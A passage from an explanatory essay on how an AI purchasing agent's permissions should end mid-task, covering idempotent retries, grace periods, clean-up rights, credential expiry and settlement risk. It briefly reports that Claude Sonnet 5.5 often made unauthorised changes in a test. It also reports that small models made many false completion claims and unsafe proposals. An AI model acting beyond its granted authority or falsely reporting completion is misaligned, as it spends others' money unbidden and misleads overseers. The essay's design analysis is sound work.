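### How an idempotency key works

An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. A payment isn't, but the hall can make it so with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the agent's software sends with every attempt at the same payment. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) describes how a web service should respond to a request that includes a key. It is an Internet-Draft that expired in April 2026, but Stripe, Adyen, PayPal and many others already use such keys.

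| What the hall's server finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A new key | Carry out the payment and report the result |
| A key whose request has finished | Return the first result, whether success or error |
| A key whose request is still running | Return a conflict error (409) |
| A known key with different contents | Return an error (422) |

The server can keep a fingerprint of the first request, such as a checksum, to detect whether a later request with the same key has different contents. If the agent reused the key for a payment of $5,500, the server would return an error instead of the receipt for $6,000.

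In v1, the older version of its interface, Stripe saves the status code and body of the first response once it has begun executing the request. It keeps the key for at least 24 hours and may then delete it, after which a retry with that key counts as a new request, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. Suppose the deadline falls on a Friday and a manager renews the grant at nine on Monday. The key is then 64 hours old, and a retry could charge the firm another $6,000. Stripe advises customers to stop retrying after 24 hours, whether with the old key or a new one, and to find out what happened by other means.

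### Why the record and the effect belong together

A key protects the firm only if the server records it in the same step as the payment. If the server took the $6,000 and crashed before recording the key, it would treat the retry as a new payment and charge the firm again. If it recorded the key first and crashed before taking the money, it would answer the retry with a receipt for a payment that never happened.

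*Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2015) solves this for RAMCloud, a storage system that keeps its data in memory. Its mechanism, RIFL, makes each change and creates a completion record, containing the request's identifier and result, in a single atomic step. RIFL stores the record beside the changed data, so if that data moves to another machine after a crash, a retry still finds the record. This adds 530 nanoseconds to a write that otherwise takes 13.5 microseconds, or just under 4%.

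The hall's job is harder because a bank moves the money, outside the hall's own database. The hall's server needs a second key for the request to the bank and has to store that key before sending the request.

Even a request that looks harmless to repeat may need a record. Suppose the agent sets the event date to Thursday and the reply gets lost. A colleague then changes the date to Friday, and the agent repeats its request. This moves the event back to Thursday and undoes the colleague's change. Lee and colleagues use a similar example to show that idempotent operations aren't enough by themselves.

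Each RIFL client holds a lease that it must keep renewing, and the servers check the lease on every request. The servers delete a record once the client has confirmed that it received the result, or once the lease has lapsed. RIFL's designers also decided against deleting records after a fixed time, because a client cut off for longer could then repeat a finished request without anyone noticing. A client with a lapsed lease may never learn whether its last request succeeded, but it can't accidentally repeat it.

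None of this works if the second attempt carries a different key. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that after a timeout, an agent may make a new plan that changes the details, splits the request or switches tools. If the purchasing agent tried two payments of $3,000, or paid by card instead of bank transfer, the hall would treat each one as a new payment. The firm's software should therefore create the key itself, tie it to the purpose (the hall payment for this event) and store it before sending anything. It should also block every other payment for the same purpose until someone finds out what happened to the first.

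### The retry at 17:00:03

Suppose the agent's credential expires with the grant, and at 17:00:03 the agent repeats the request with the original key. A server that checks credentials first replies with 401, the code for a missing or invalid credential, and never looks up the key. The agent still doesn't know what happened to the $6,000.

The agent could easily mistake this refusal for a failed payment and try to pay some other way. But Stripe rejects a request with an invalid credential before execution begins and stores no result for it, so someone with a valid credential can still use the original key within 24 hours of the first attempt. Jena and Dalal set no general rule for 401 errors and refer clients to each service's documentation.

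The server has a good reason to check the caller before looking up the key. Jena and Dalal warn that an attacker who guesses a key could fetch another customer's stored results. To prevent that, the server needs to know only who is asking, so the firm could give the agent a separate credential that proves its identity but doesn't authorize spending. The server could then verify the agent's identity, look up the key, and check the grant only if the request would start something new.

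| What happened to the first attempt | Reply if the server checks the credential first | Reply if the server looks up the key before checking the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Never received | 401 | No payment under this key, and the grant has ended |
| Refused | 401 | The original refusal |
| Paid | 401 | The original receipt |
| Still in progress | 401 | A payment is in progress |

A lookup result of "No payment under this key" is more informative after the 17:00:00 deadline. Before then, the first request could still arrive and be accepted. Afterwards, a hall that checks the grant on receipt will refuse the request, so the firm can treat the hall as unpaid. This assumes that the lookup covers payments the hall has accepted but not yet processed.

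### Whether a retry is a new use of authority

One could argue that the agent needs no new permission to retry. It requested a single $6,000 payment while the grant was valid, and the key identifies the second message as the same request. If the hall already has the money, the retry only returns a receipt.

But if the first request never arrived, the retry causes the payment, three seconds after the firm wanted spending to stop. The agent can't tell in advance whether the retry will only confirm an earlier payment or make a new one. Repeating a request should therefore count as a new use of authority whenever it could cause an effect that the first attempt didn't.

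The effect of a retry with the same idempotency key depends on the service. In Stripe's v1 interface, a retry returns the stored result, even if that result was an error. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, v2 runs failed or partly failed work again if the retry comes within 30 days. A payment that failed at 16:59:58 could then go through under the same key three weeks after the grant had ended, if the agent still had a working credential.

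If the hall never received the first request, it has only the agent's word that there was one, and an agent could describe any late purchase as a retry. The hall's server should therefore require a valid grant for anything it still has to execute, even if the firm argues that it decided in time and shouldn't lose the hall to a slow network. The server should still return existing results to an identified caller. If it can't treat these cases differently, the agent shouldn't send the retry after 17:00:00.

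### Other ways to find out

The agent can also learn what happened without sending the payment request again.

| Method | Permission the agent needs after 17:00:00 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Status query | To read the record of this payment | "Not found" may come too early |
| Signed receipt | None | It can get lost along with the reply |
| Notice from the hall | None | It may arrive late or not at all |
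| Inquiry by a person | None, because the person uses their own | It takes longer |

A read-only status query can't spend money, so the firm can safely keep that permission active after the grant expires, for a period it sets beforehand. However, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* explains that a query can report the current state accurately while an earlier request is still in progress, and that its answer can also lag behind the payments. Suppose the hall accepts nothing after 17:00:00, settles or drops every accepted payment within two minutes, and updates its status page within one more. The firm can then rely on "not found" from 17:03:00. Without those limits, it can never rely on that answer. "Paid" can also be out of date if somebody has since refunded the money.

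Anyone can verify a receipt that the hall has signed, even if the agent has no working credential. This would help the firm's accountants, who might not want to take the agent's word. But the hall would normally send the receipt in the reply that went missing, so a missing receipt doesn't show that the payment failed, and the hall needs a second way to send it, such as email to the firm.

Stripe sends notices, known as *webhooks*, to a server the customer chooses. The firm should check each notice's signature to rule out forgeries, and put its own reference in the payment details so that it can match notices to payments. After an internal error, Stripe tries to repair the failed operation and sends notices about anything the repair created. In v1, however, the error stored under the key doesn't change, so an agent that relied on retries alone could receive the same error all evening even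 though the payment had gone through.

A person can check the payment company's records or phone the hall, and then decide what to do. For the launch event, that person has until 18:00, when the hold lapses. The firm should route the hall's notices to a server that works without the agent, allow the status query after the permission expires, and name someone to call the hall if the outcome is still unknown at 17:30.

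### A test of evidence-guided recovery

*Evidence-Guided Recovery* has software choose among these methods. The software starts with a list of possible histories and removes those that contradict what it has observed. It then permits an action only if the action would add no violation in any remaining history. For the hall, it would forbid a second payment without a key, because that would pay twice in two of the four histories. It would allow a retry with a valid key if the agent still had authority. The software counts a task as complete only if the task's goal holds in every remaining history and will still hold after any pending effects arrive.

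The researchers wrote 20 simulated scenarios with 37 hidden histories and compared five ways of choosing the next action. Four of them each completed 28 of the 37: a planner that looked up to six moves ahead, a method that looked only one move ahead, a set of fixed rules, and a second set that put status queries first. The fifth, stopping at once, completed two. The planner incurred 4 fewer units of simulated fees than the first set of rules, which incurred 192. It also took 9.5 seconds of computing time, compared with 0.14 for those rules, so simple rules were good enough for these scenarios.

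The planner's failures show more clearly what the firm needs from the hall. Three of the nine came from a scenario where the service offered no status query. In one of these, the task had succeeded, but the software had no evidence of it. Two more came from a scenario where an effect arrived after the task's deadline. The study also included three cases on the timing of authority. The planner succeeded when the service checked authority on accepting a request, and when the service enforced it at the moment of the effect. It failed when authority was supposed to hold at the moment of the effect but the service didn't enforce this. No choice of next action could have prevented the failure.

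In the second experiment, two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, proposed the actions. Each worked through 29 of the histories twice, once with only the evidence and once with the planner's recommended next action as well. The same safety check blocked harmful proposals in both conditions.

| Result over 58 runs in each condition | Evidence only | Evidence and recommendation |
|---|---|---|
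| Tasks completed with proof | 9 | 30 |
| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Proposals rejected as unsafe | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

The models completed statistically significantly more tasks with the recommendation (p = 0.0078), including every task they completed without it. Four runs in each condition were already complete before the model acted, so with evidence alone the models finished only 5 of the 54 runs that required action. All 21 extra completions came from 8 of the 19 scenario groups. In the other 11 groups, the models completed 9 of 30 runs in each condition.

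The researchers didn't test recommendations from the fixed rules, which might have helped just as much, given that the rules matched the planner in the first experiment. The models were small, and the scenario groups were the same ones used to develop the system. The biggest limitation is that the software received a complete list of what each service might do, including the possible results and delays of future attempts, and no hall publishes such a list. The study supports having fixed software decide when a retry is safe, because models given the evidence mostly proposed actions that the check had to block. It doesn't show how well that software would work if it had to infer a real service's behaviour.

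### Keeping the payment on the books

Until someone finds out what happened, the firm has to treat the $6,000 as possibly spent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a user who revokes a grant after a request has timed out. The revocation blocks the retry, but the outcome of the first request is still unknown. The survey advises keeping a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the authorization the agent used to submit it. For the hall payment, that record would contain the key, the amount, the time 16:59:58, the version of the grant and the outcome "unknown".

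The record should remain when the grant ends. If a manager issues a new grant at 17:20 and the software resets the budget, an agent could pay the hall again without exceeding any limit. The survey proposes linking pending requests to their grants and to the money reserved for them, then updating all three when the service reports that a request was completed or cancelled. It presents this as a direction for research and includes no test of it. It also notes that money reserved for an unresolved payment isn't available for other work. With $3,000 committed to the displays and $6,000 in doubt, a renewed grant under the same $12,000 limit would leave the agent $3,000 to spend, or $9,000 if the hall confirmed that it had received nothing.

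## Grace periods and permission to clean up

The firm's books now show that it may have spent $6,000, but at 17:00:01 the agent has no permission to ask the hall about the payment, let alone cancel the displays. The firm could have included a grace period in the grant, but "five minutes' grace" alone would be too vague because it can mean three different permissions.

### Three kinds of grace

The smallest kind lets a step finish if the agent began it in time. A much larger one lets the agent finish the whole task. The third is *clean-up permission*, which lets the agent find out what happened and cancel, refund or release what it began, but not buy anything. For the launch event, the firm could write them into the grant like this:

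| | Finish a step | Finish the task | Clean up only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Complete a payment sent before 17:00:00 | Send the invitations | Look up the payment, refund it, cancel the displays, release the hold |
| Objects | The hall payment, by its idempotency key | The 200 guests on the list | The payment, print order and hold, by reference number |
| Amount | The $6,000 already requested | No new spending | Charges of up to $1,500, no purchases |
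| End time | 17:00:09 | 17:15:01 | 17:00:16 |
| Renewal by the agent | No | No | No |

Permission to clean up needs to list orders by reference number, because permission to "cancel orders" would also cover a print order that another department placed last week. It also needs a spending limit, because cancelling incurs charges. If the agent could renew its own grace period, the firm would never know when the work had to stop.

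### The latest safe start

Suppose a payment to the hall can take up to 8 seconds, and the hall's clock and the firm's can disagree by 1 second. To be sure that a payment finishes before the grant expires, the agent has to send it by

latest start = expiry − longest duration − clock difference
= 17:00:00 − 8 s − 1 s = 16:59:51.

The agent sent its payment at 16:59:58, seven seconds too late, and the firm's software should have refused to send it. The firm would then have known at five o'clock that the displays were on order, the hall was on hold until 18:00, and the $6,000 had not been sent. Someone could have paid for the hall in the next hour or cancelled the displays for $1,200.

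The same rule applies to cancelling. If the printer takes up to 5 seconds to accept a cancellation, the agent must send it by 16:59:54. The last chance to cancel the displays under the original grant therefore comes three seconds before the last chance to pay for the hall. An agent that discovers at 16:59:58 that it may no longer pay is also too late to cancel.

The alternative is to let the agent start steps until 17:00:00 and give them until 17:00:09 to finish. This gains nine seconds of working time, but a grace period in the firm's own records makes no difference if the hall's server rejects everything it hasn't processed by 17:00:00. The latest start time doesn't depend on the hall's server, so it's the better choice unless those seconds are valuable.

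Both calculations need the longest time a step can take, including retries, not the average. If 1% of payments take more than 8 seconds, about 1% of those sent 8 seconds before the permission expires will still be unfinished when it does.

The clock allowance can also be much larger than a second. AWS denies requests that arrive more than five minutes after their timestamp. That rule concerns the age of a request, but a hall that applied the same leeway to the grant's expiry would accept new payments until 17:05:00. A firm planning for clocks five minutes apart would need to stop sending payments at 16:54:52.

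### How long clean-up takes

To back out completely, the agent first asks the hall whether the money arrived, then requests the refund, then cancels the displays. In sequence, this needs

The grace period is 16 seconds, which allows 2 seconds for the status query, 8 for the refund, 5 for the cancellation and 1 for differences between the clocks.

If the agent starts cleaning up at 17:00:00, its permission has to last until 17:00:16. The firm could instead set aside time for the clean-up before five, so that the agent needs no permission afterwards. The last payment can take up to 8 seconds and the clean-up up to 15, and the clocks can differ by up to 1 second, so the agent would have to send that payment by 16:59:36, 24 seconds before five.

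Sixteen seconds allows for only one attempt at each step. With a second attempt at each, clean-up could take up to 31 seconds. Running the cancellation alongside the other two steps would cut the 16 seconds to 11, but the agent would then cancel the displays before it knew whether the firm had a hall.

The status query is the least reliable part of this estimate. If the hall's records lag and "not found" is reliable only from 17:03:00, the agent has to query again then, and its permission has to last until 17:03:16. To choose an end time, the firm needs to know how long the hall's records can lag.

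### Waiting for a person

Waiting for a person's approval can extend clean-up from seconds to hours. If a manager has to approve the refund and may take two hours to answer, clean-up could last until 19:00:16. The printer would have been cutting boards all that time, and if the payment had never arrived, the hall's hold would have lapsed an hour before clean-up ended.

The agent doesn't need clean-up permission for all those hours. The firm can let the permission end at 17:00:16 and issue another short one when the manager says yes. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents that treats approval and permission as separate requirements. When a person approves an action, the system rechecks the agent, the target and the exact details of the original request. The approval can't make up for a missing permission. If the manager said yes at 19:00, two hours after the permission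 ended, the agent still couldn't act unless somebody also issued a new one.

The firm should also decide what happens if nobody answers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* defines several ways to interrupt an agent. Pausing can have a timeout and deferring an action has a deadline, but its definition of escalating a decision to a person includes neither. A firm using this design could add a rule that cancels the displays at 17:30 if the manager hasn't replied.

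### How Kubernetes shuts programs down

Engineers already use short grace periods when shutting down software. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, groups them into units called pods. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, when someone deletes a pod, the system asks its programs to stop and normally gives them 30 seconds to finish open work and clean up. During that time, load balancers stop sending the pod regular new traffic. After the grace period, the system forcibly ends any program still running.

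A developer can add a clean-up command that runs before Kubernetes sends the request to stop. If the command is still running when the grace period ends, Kubernetes allows one extension of 2 seconds. If the command needs longer than the default grace period, the developer has to set a longer one in advance, sized in the same way as the 16 seconds above.

Kubernetes sends helper programs marked as *sidecars* the request to stop only after the main programs have finished, so that they remain available while the main programs need them. An agent's log and its connection to the hall should likewise stay open until the refund is done. If the software that manages the shutdown restarts during the wait, Kubernetes begins the full grace period again. A grant that allowed "16 seconds after the agent receives the stop signal" could be extended in the same way, so the firm should write the end as a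 clock time.

The comparison has limits, because this procedure controls how long a program runs, not what it may do. A program with a working payment credential could still make purchases during its 30 seconds. Forcing the program to stop also doesn't undo a payment that has already reached the hall.

### When Terraform's credentials expired

Some tools have lost permission before they could record what they had done. HashiCorp's tool Terraform creates servers, networks and databases from a written description. It keeps a record, called the *state*, of everything it has created, so that later runs can change or remove those resources. Teams often keep the state in cloud storage, and Terraform needs a credential to reach it.

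A user's note on the Japanese programming site Zenn, *terraform 実行中断時のメモ* ("Memo on an interrupted Terraform run"), describes a run in which Terraform was creating a network gateway when, the author believes, its token expired. Terraform then couldn't save its state because the storage service rejected the same token. It wrote the state to a local file called `errored.tfstate` and warned that running the job again would create a second, conflicting version. HashiCorp's *Recover Terraform State From Failed Apply Run* explains that the user can restore the state by uploading this file as the latest version. To do this, someone has to find the file and have a working credential.

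Terraform can also lock the state so that two runs don't change it at once. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Delete terraform state lock* tells staff to delete the lock record if runs repeatedly fail to get the lock, because an earlier run probably failed to release it. It doesn't explain why the earlier run failed, but an expired credential could leave the lock in place if Terraform needed that credential to remove it.

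When a task fails after its credentials expire, the expiry may be only part of the cause. In *Incoherent state due to credentials expiration*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, olivier.bourdon reported using 20-minute credentials to create a search service. The credentials expired while Terraform was waiting for the service to be ready. When he ran Terraform again, it tried to create the service a second time and failed because it already existed. He then set a 15-minute limit on the creation step, so that it timed out while the credentials still worked, and got the same error. Terraform had recorded the unfinished service both times, which pointed to a bug in the component that connects it to AWS, one that longer-lived credentials would have hidden but not fixed.

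In these cases the credential had expired but the user's permission to do the work had not, so renewing the credential was reasonable. But renewal may not be possible partway through a job. According to one reply in *Renewing AWS Session Token During apply*, a forum thread about a job that outlasted its 60-minute session, Terraform can renew only credentials it requested itself, so a user with no longer-lived credentials to start from has to finish the job before the temporary ones expire. The latest safe start therefore applies here too, with an hour instead of nine seconds.

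The purchasing agent needs to keep its idempotency key, order numbers and unanswered requests somewhere that doesn't depend on the expiring credential. If it also holds a lock on a shared budget or event file, the grant should include permission to release that lock after five. Keeping these records and releasing the lock don't affect the hall or the printer, so there's little reason to refuse either.

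### Whether permission to buy includes permission to cancel

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* implies that an agent may cancel displays it had permission to order, even if the grant doesn't mention clean-up. Under its rule, a policy that permits an action on some condition "implicitly authorizes the compensation" if that condition later becomes false. Zhang takes the opposite position. *Agent libOS* doesn't currently compensate for outside effects, and Zhang writes that any future compensation function would have to be a new operation with its own authority and audit record.

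Neither paper tests its position on an expiring grant. Suppose that the condition on the agent's purchases is that the time is before 17:00:00. The two rules would then give these results:

| Situation | Permission to buy includes permission to cancel | Cancelling needs its own permission |
|---|---|---|
| At 17:00:00, the displays are on order and the hall is unpaid | The agent can cancel at once for $1,200 | The agent has to wait while the printer keeps cutting |
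| The agent has sent 120 invitations when the grant ends | The agent can cancel the hall those guests are coming to | Someone at the firm decides |
| A week later, everything is ready for the event | The agent can still cancel everything | The agent can do nothing |

The first row is the strongest case for an implied permission. The firm let the agent place a $3,000 order on the printer's terms, which included the cancellation charge. It would be odd to trust the agent to place the order but not to cancel it, especially when waiting makes things worse.

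The other two rows show why this isn't enough. Cancelling can hurt people who weren't affected by the original purchase. And a condition based on time stays false once the deadline has passed, so the rule would apply to a successful event as much as to a failed one. The architecture's safeguard against this is too strict. It limits an agent's authority to permissions that haven't expired, so the agent couldn't cancel anything after five, including the displays in the first row.

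One way to reconcile the two parts of the architecture, though the paper doesn't state it explicitly, is to have the software that enforces the firm's policy do the cancelling with its own credential. That software could follow the instructions for compensating the action, which the architecture already requires an approval to include.

Zhang's rule gives the better result in the last two rows, and the firm can fix the rule's problem in the first row by issuing the separate permission at 16:40, along with the grant. The firm can state that this permission applies only if the task is unfinished at 17:00:00 and no invitation has gone out. The agent then has explicit permission to clean up when it needs to, but not when the event is going ahead.

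### Who should do the cleaning up

The firm still has to choose who will use this permission. It has four main options:

| Arrangement | Works if the agent has crashed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets a narrow clean-up credential at the start | No | Whoever steals it can call off the event |
| A separate service cleans up with its own credential | Yes | It needs a complete log and has access to many tasks |
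| The hall or printer releases the booking automatically | Yes | It helps only with things the firm hasn't yet bought |
| A person at the firm cleans up | Yes | It can take hours |

*Agent libOS* contains a good model for the narrow credential, although Zhang designed it for releasing sensitive data to an outside recipient. Each release specifies one operation, one recipient, the exact content and a deadline. The agent can use the release only once and can't pass it on. If the outcome is unknown, the release counts as used, and the system won't repeat the action automatically.

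A clean-up credential would need two changes. At 16:40 the printer hasn't yet issued an order number, so the firm's software would have to wait until the agent placed the order to create the permission to cancel it. The credential should also allow repeated attempts under the same idempotency key. Otherwise, a refund request that gets no answer at 17:00:08 would use up the only credential, even though repeating the request with the same key couldn't produce a second refund.

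If someone stole this credential, the firm could lose at most $1,500 in charges and the event itself. A thief with an extended version of the full grant could also spend the remaining $3,000.

For the launch event, a combination works best. The unpaid hold can lapse on its own. A separate service should handle the lookup and the displays, because it can act within seconds and doesn't depend on the agent. If the hall reliably reports that it received no payment, the service cancels the displays. If the hall has the money, only the invitations remain, and a person should decide whether to send them or back out. That person should get a call straight away. The hall's refund can wait, but keeping the event possible during a delay could raise the firm's charge for the displays from $1,200 to the full $3,000.

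### Whether grace is only a later deadline

A grace period may have the same effect as moving the deadline to 17:00:16, because an agent that knows about the extra time may plan to use it and then run out of time again.

The objection is mostly right about grace that covers the whole task. If the firm is happy for the agent to send the invitations at 17:05, it should set the grant to end at 17:15:01 and say so. The exception is a task that has passed its pivot, such as a half-sent mailing. The firm may want to let the agent send the remaining invitations but not start a mailing after the deadline.

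Clean-up permission is different because the agent can do less after 17:00:00 than before. It can't place an order, choose a supplier or pay anything except the agreed charges, so waiting for the grace period doesn't help it make a purchase. The firm can make this more secure by giving the permission to a separate service, so that the model planning the purchases can't use it.

Clean-up can still be unfinished when its grace period ends. For example, a cancellation sent at 17:00:12 might have no answer at 17:00:16. A second grace period would only postpone the problem, so the service should stop, save the information it has and hand the open items to a named person, who has their own authority to act.

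### What Anthropic tells Claude about stopping midway

The limits described so far are all in the software around the model, but a model's developer can also try to shape what the model does when a task might have to stop halfway. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, compares a model with doubts about a task to a surgeon, who should decline a worrying operation beforehand rather than stop partway through. Anthropic ideally wants Claude to raise concerns before it starts, because an incomplete action can sometimes do more harm than either finishing or never starting.

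The passage is about doubts, not expired permissions, but it applies at 16:40, when the agent could have warned the firm that the invitations were due too late.

The surgeon comparison does not give the agent permission to carry on after five. In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude to stay within the limits set by those it works for and to avoid actions they have prohibited. It also asks Claude to comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause or stop, and to express any disagreement openly while complying. Anthropic's reason is that doing nothing is rarely harmful. For the purchasing agent, doing nothing could cost $9,000 if nobody else claims the refund or cancels the displays. The agent should still stop, but the firm has to make sure somebody else is ready to act.

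Anthropic says Claude's behaviour may not always match these intentions. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made no unauthorised change when it received a notice, but often made one when it had only a tool for checking the status. A firm using such a model should therefore have its software announce the last safe start at 16:59:51 and block any later payment, whether or not the model has checked the time.

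## What the counterparty stands to lose

Banks have long had to deal with trading partners that stop halfway through a trade. On 26 June 1974, the German authorities withdrew the licence of Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that traded heavily in foreign currency. Several banks had already paid Herstatt Deutsche marks in Germany that day and expected dollars in return a few hours later in New York.

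According to *Settlement Risk in Foreign Exchange Transactions*, a 1996 report by the Bank for International Settlements, Herstatt's business ended at 15:30 in Frankfurt, after the German interbank payment system had closed for the day. It was then 10:30 in New York, where the bank that made Herstatt's dollar payments stopped sending them. The other banks could not take back the marks they had paid, and nobody was going to send them the dollars they were owed.

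Estimates of the losses differ, partly because they measure different things. Galati (2002), in *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank*, estimates that Herstatt still had $200 million of transactions to settle. The banks that had paid became unsecured creditors and might recover part of their money, so the final loss could be smaller. American Banker's *‘Icon of Systemic Risk’ Haunts Industry Decades After Demise* (2011) puts the losses of banks around the world at about $620 million, which may include deposits and other claims on Herstatt. The Spectator (1974) reported that one London bank, Hill Samuel, lost about £9.5 million because it could not collect dollars for its marks.

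### Losing the payment or losing the deal

Some of Herstatt's trading partners had not paid yet, because their trades were due later. They lost money too, but much less per trade. Suppose two banks had each agreed to buy $1 million from Herstatt with marks. The first has already paid and could lose the whole $1 million. The second still has its marks and can buy the dollars elsewhere, so if dollars now cost 2% more, it loses $20,000.

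The first bank faces *principal risk*, the risk of handing over its side of a deal and getting nothing back. The second faces *replacement risk*, the risk that a substitute deal will cost more. For the launch event, the hall faces a replacement loss if the firm drops its booking and the next customer pays only $5,500. The printer faces something closer to principal risk, because it can't get back the hours it has spent cutting boards.

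The damage also spread to banks that had never dealt with Herstatt. New York banks held back payments until they had received the money to cover them, and Galati reports that the gross amount moving through the city's payment system fell by an estimated 60% over three days. To get payments moving again, the New York banks agreed to let senders recall payments until the next morning. Coombs (1974), in *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations*, credits this agreement with a considerable recovery in trading.

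But it moved the uncertainty to the recipients. Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt Bank*, describes how London's main banks protested that they no longer knew whether money they had received was theirs to keep. The hall would face the same uncertainty if a firm reserved the right to recall every agent payment after expiry. It would have $6,000 in its account at five o'clock but couldn't safely turn away another customer until the recall period ended.

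### Payment versus payment

Banks can remove principal risk with *payment versus payment*, which makes both payments at the same moment so that neither goes through without the other. CLS runs the largest such service. It is a bank that opened in September 2002 and is owned mainly by large international banks.

Members send CLS the details of their trades, normally by midnight Central European Time. CLS calculates the net amount each member owes in each currency, which members pay between 07:00 and noon. CLS settles each trade on its own books by crediting the buyer and debiting the seller at the same time. If Herstatt's trades had gone through such a system, the other banks would not have given up their marks until the dollars were available.

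They would still have needed dollars, because CLS doesn't promise to settle every trade if a member fails to pay in. A bank may end the day still holding its marks and have to buy dollars at a worse price, or find them in a hurry to pay its own bills. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), a BIS study, notes that payment versus payment alone removes neither risk. The Federal Reserve has separate guidelines for principal risk and replacement risk. Under them, banks should use payment versus payment against principal risk where they can, and manage replacement risk until they have confirmed settlement.

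A little principal risk remains even at CLS. CLS requires each member's balance across all currencies to stay at zero or above, and values the balance cautiously in case exchange rates move. If a member failed when rates had moved further than this valuation allowed for, the surviving members might have to share the loss.

In April 2025, payment versus payment covered only 36% of the more than $14 trillion that banks settled on an average day, while 10%, or about $1.4 trillion, had no protection against principal loss. About a quarter of that unprotected amount could have gone through a payment-versus-payment system. Often the other party had no access to one, or the trade was due the same day and had missed the cut-off.

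An agent making purchases minutes before its deadline would have the same trouble with cut-offs. For the printer, the larger obstacle is that nobody can hold an evening's work as an entry in an account, the way CLS holds both sides of a currency trade. A third party could exchange the finished displays for $3,000, but by then the printer would already have paid for the board and labour.

### When exposure begins and ends

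In the BIS report, a bank's exposure starts when it can no longer cancel its own payment without someone else's consent, and ends when it has received the other currency and that receipt is final. The report's five stages also apply to the printer, assuming that the printer bills on delivery.

| Stage | A bank selling marks for dollars | The printer |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable | It can still cancel its payment | It has accepted the order and spent nothing |
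| Irrevocable | It can't cancel, and the dollars aren't due yet | It is cutting boards, and payment isn't due yet |
| Uncertain | The dollars are due, and it hasn't established whether they came | Payment is due, and it hasn't checked its account |
| Failed | It knows the dollars didn't come | It knows the firm hasn't paid |
| Settled | It has the dollars for good | It has the money for good |

A bank's minimum exposure is the sum of its irrevocable and failed trades, and its maximum also includes the uncertain ones. Central banks surveyed about 80 banks and found that most spent one to two business days in the irrevocable stage, and many needed another one or two to find out whether the money had arrived. Yet many of the banks counted only a single day's trades as at risk. A printer that checks its account once a week would similarly underestimate how much it could lose if its customers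 didn't pay.

A party can remain exposed even when it knows the other side has sent a payment. In July 1991, an institution in London paid sterling to the bank BCCI, which had told its New York correspondent the day before to send the dollars. A credit limit held the dollar payment in a queue. Shortly before 4 p.m., the correspondent heard from BCCI's provisional liquidators and cancelled the payment, so the London institution lost the full amount. The BIS notes that the loss would almost certainly not have happened without the credit limit, which was meant to reduce risk among the banks in the New York system.

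Something similar could happen to the payment for the hall. If it waits in a queue after 16:59:58 and a check of the grant removes it at 17:00:03, the check protects the firm but leaves the hall unpaid. The hall should keep treating the room as unsold until it receives the money.

### Six methods compared

The table shows how each method affects the hall or the printer if the firm's work stops at 17:00:00. It assumes that the hall could have rented the room to someone else for $6,000 and finds no later customer.

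| Method | The counterparty's position | How long it lasts | Largest loss | What ends the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | The hall has voted yes and must keep the room free | No fixed limit | $6,000 from another customer | The coordinator's decision |
| Hold | The hall keeps the room free | Until 18:00 | $6,000 from another customer | Confirmation, release or lapse |
| Saga | The printer is working on an order the firm may cancel | Until the firm cancels or pays | Its spending beyond the $1,200 charge | An accepted cancellation and payment of the charge |
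| Retry | The hall may receive the same payment again | As long as the agent may retry | With a working key, almost nothing; without one, the cost of refunding a duplicate | A result that both sides can match to the key |
| Finishing within grace | The hall is processing a payment sent before 17:00:00 | Until 17:00:09 | $6,000, if it turns others away and the payment then fails | Final payment or refusal |
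| Hard stop | The printer is working on an order the agent may no longer pay for or cancel | Until a person at the firm acts | Everything it has spent | A person's decision, or the printer stopping work |

The $6,000 figure appears three times, but the hall is far more likely to lose that amount in some rows than in others. Suppose there is a 2% chance each hour that another customer asks for the room. Over the 80-minute hold, the hall's expected loss is about $160. If the hall is in doubt from 17:00 on Friday until 09:00 on Monday, the chance that it turns somebody away rises to about 73%, and its expected loss rises to about $4,350.

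Tying several parties together can expose each of them to problems they had no part in. After Baring Brothers collapsed in February 1995, a bank tried to cancel a fairly small payment it had sent to Barings through a European clearing system, but the rules didn't allow it. The system settled everyone's payments together. If the bank had not agreed to borrow the money it was short, none of the 45 member banks would have settled that day, though less than 1% of the payments involved Barings. Similarly, in a two-phase commit between the hall and the printer, a printer with no complaint against the firm can lose the order because the hall votes no.

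### The printer's losses

If the printer has spent $2,000 when the firm cancels, the $1,200 charge leaves it $800 short. If the firm disowns the order and pays nothing, the printer is $2,000 short. Anything the printer can reuse reduces both shortfalls, so $300 worth of leftover uncut board would bring them down to $500 and $1,700. Boards printed with the launch date are probably worth nothing to anyone else.

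The time of the cancellation matters as well. Suppose the printer spends $1,000 on board at 16:50 and $500 an hour on labour after that, and that the whole job costs it $2,400. Ignoring anything it can reuse, its position would be:

| The order ends at | Spent so far | If the firm cancels and pays $1,200 | If the firm disowns the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00:16 | $1,086 | $114 ahead | $1,086 short |
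| 17:14 | $1,200 | Even | $1,200 short |
| 18:50 | $2,000 | $800 short | $2,000 short |
| 19:38, with the job finished | $2,400 | Too late to cancel | $2,400 short |

Clean-up that finishes within 16 seconds therefore helps the printer as much as the firm. The firm pays the same $1,200 whether its manager decides at 17:01 or 18:50, but the printer loses more than $8 for each minute of waiting. A charge that rose with the work done would give the firm a reason to hurry.

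The printer would also have made a $600 profit on the finished job. Even if the firm reimburses everything the printer has spent, the printer loses that profit unless another customer fills the evening. It can suffer this replacement loss before it has cut any boards. Which of these amounts it can claim from the firm depends on the law.

### When expiry does the undoing

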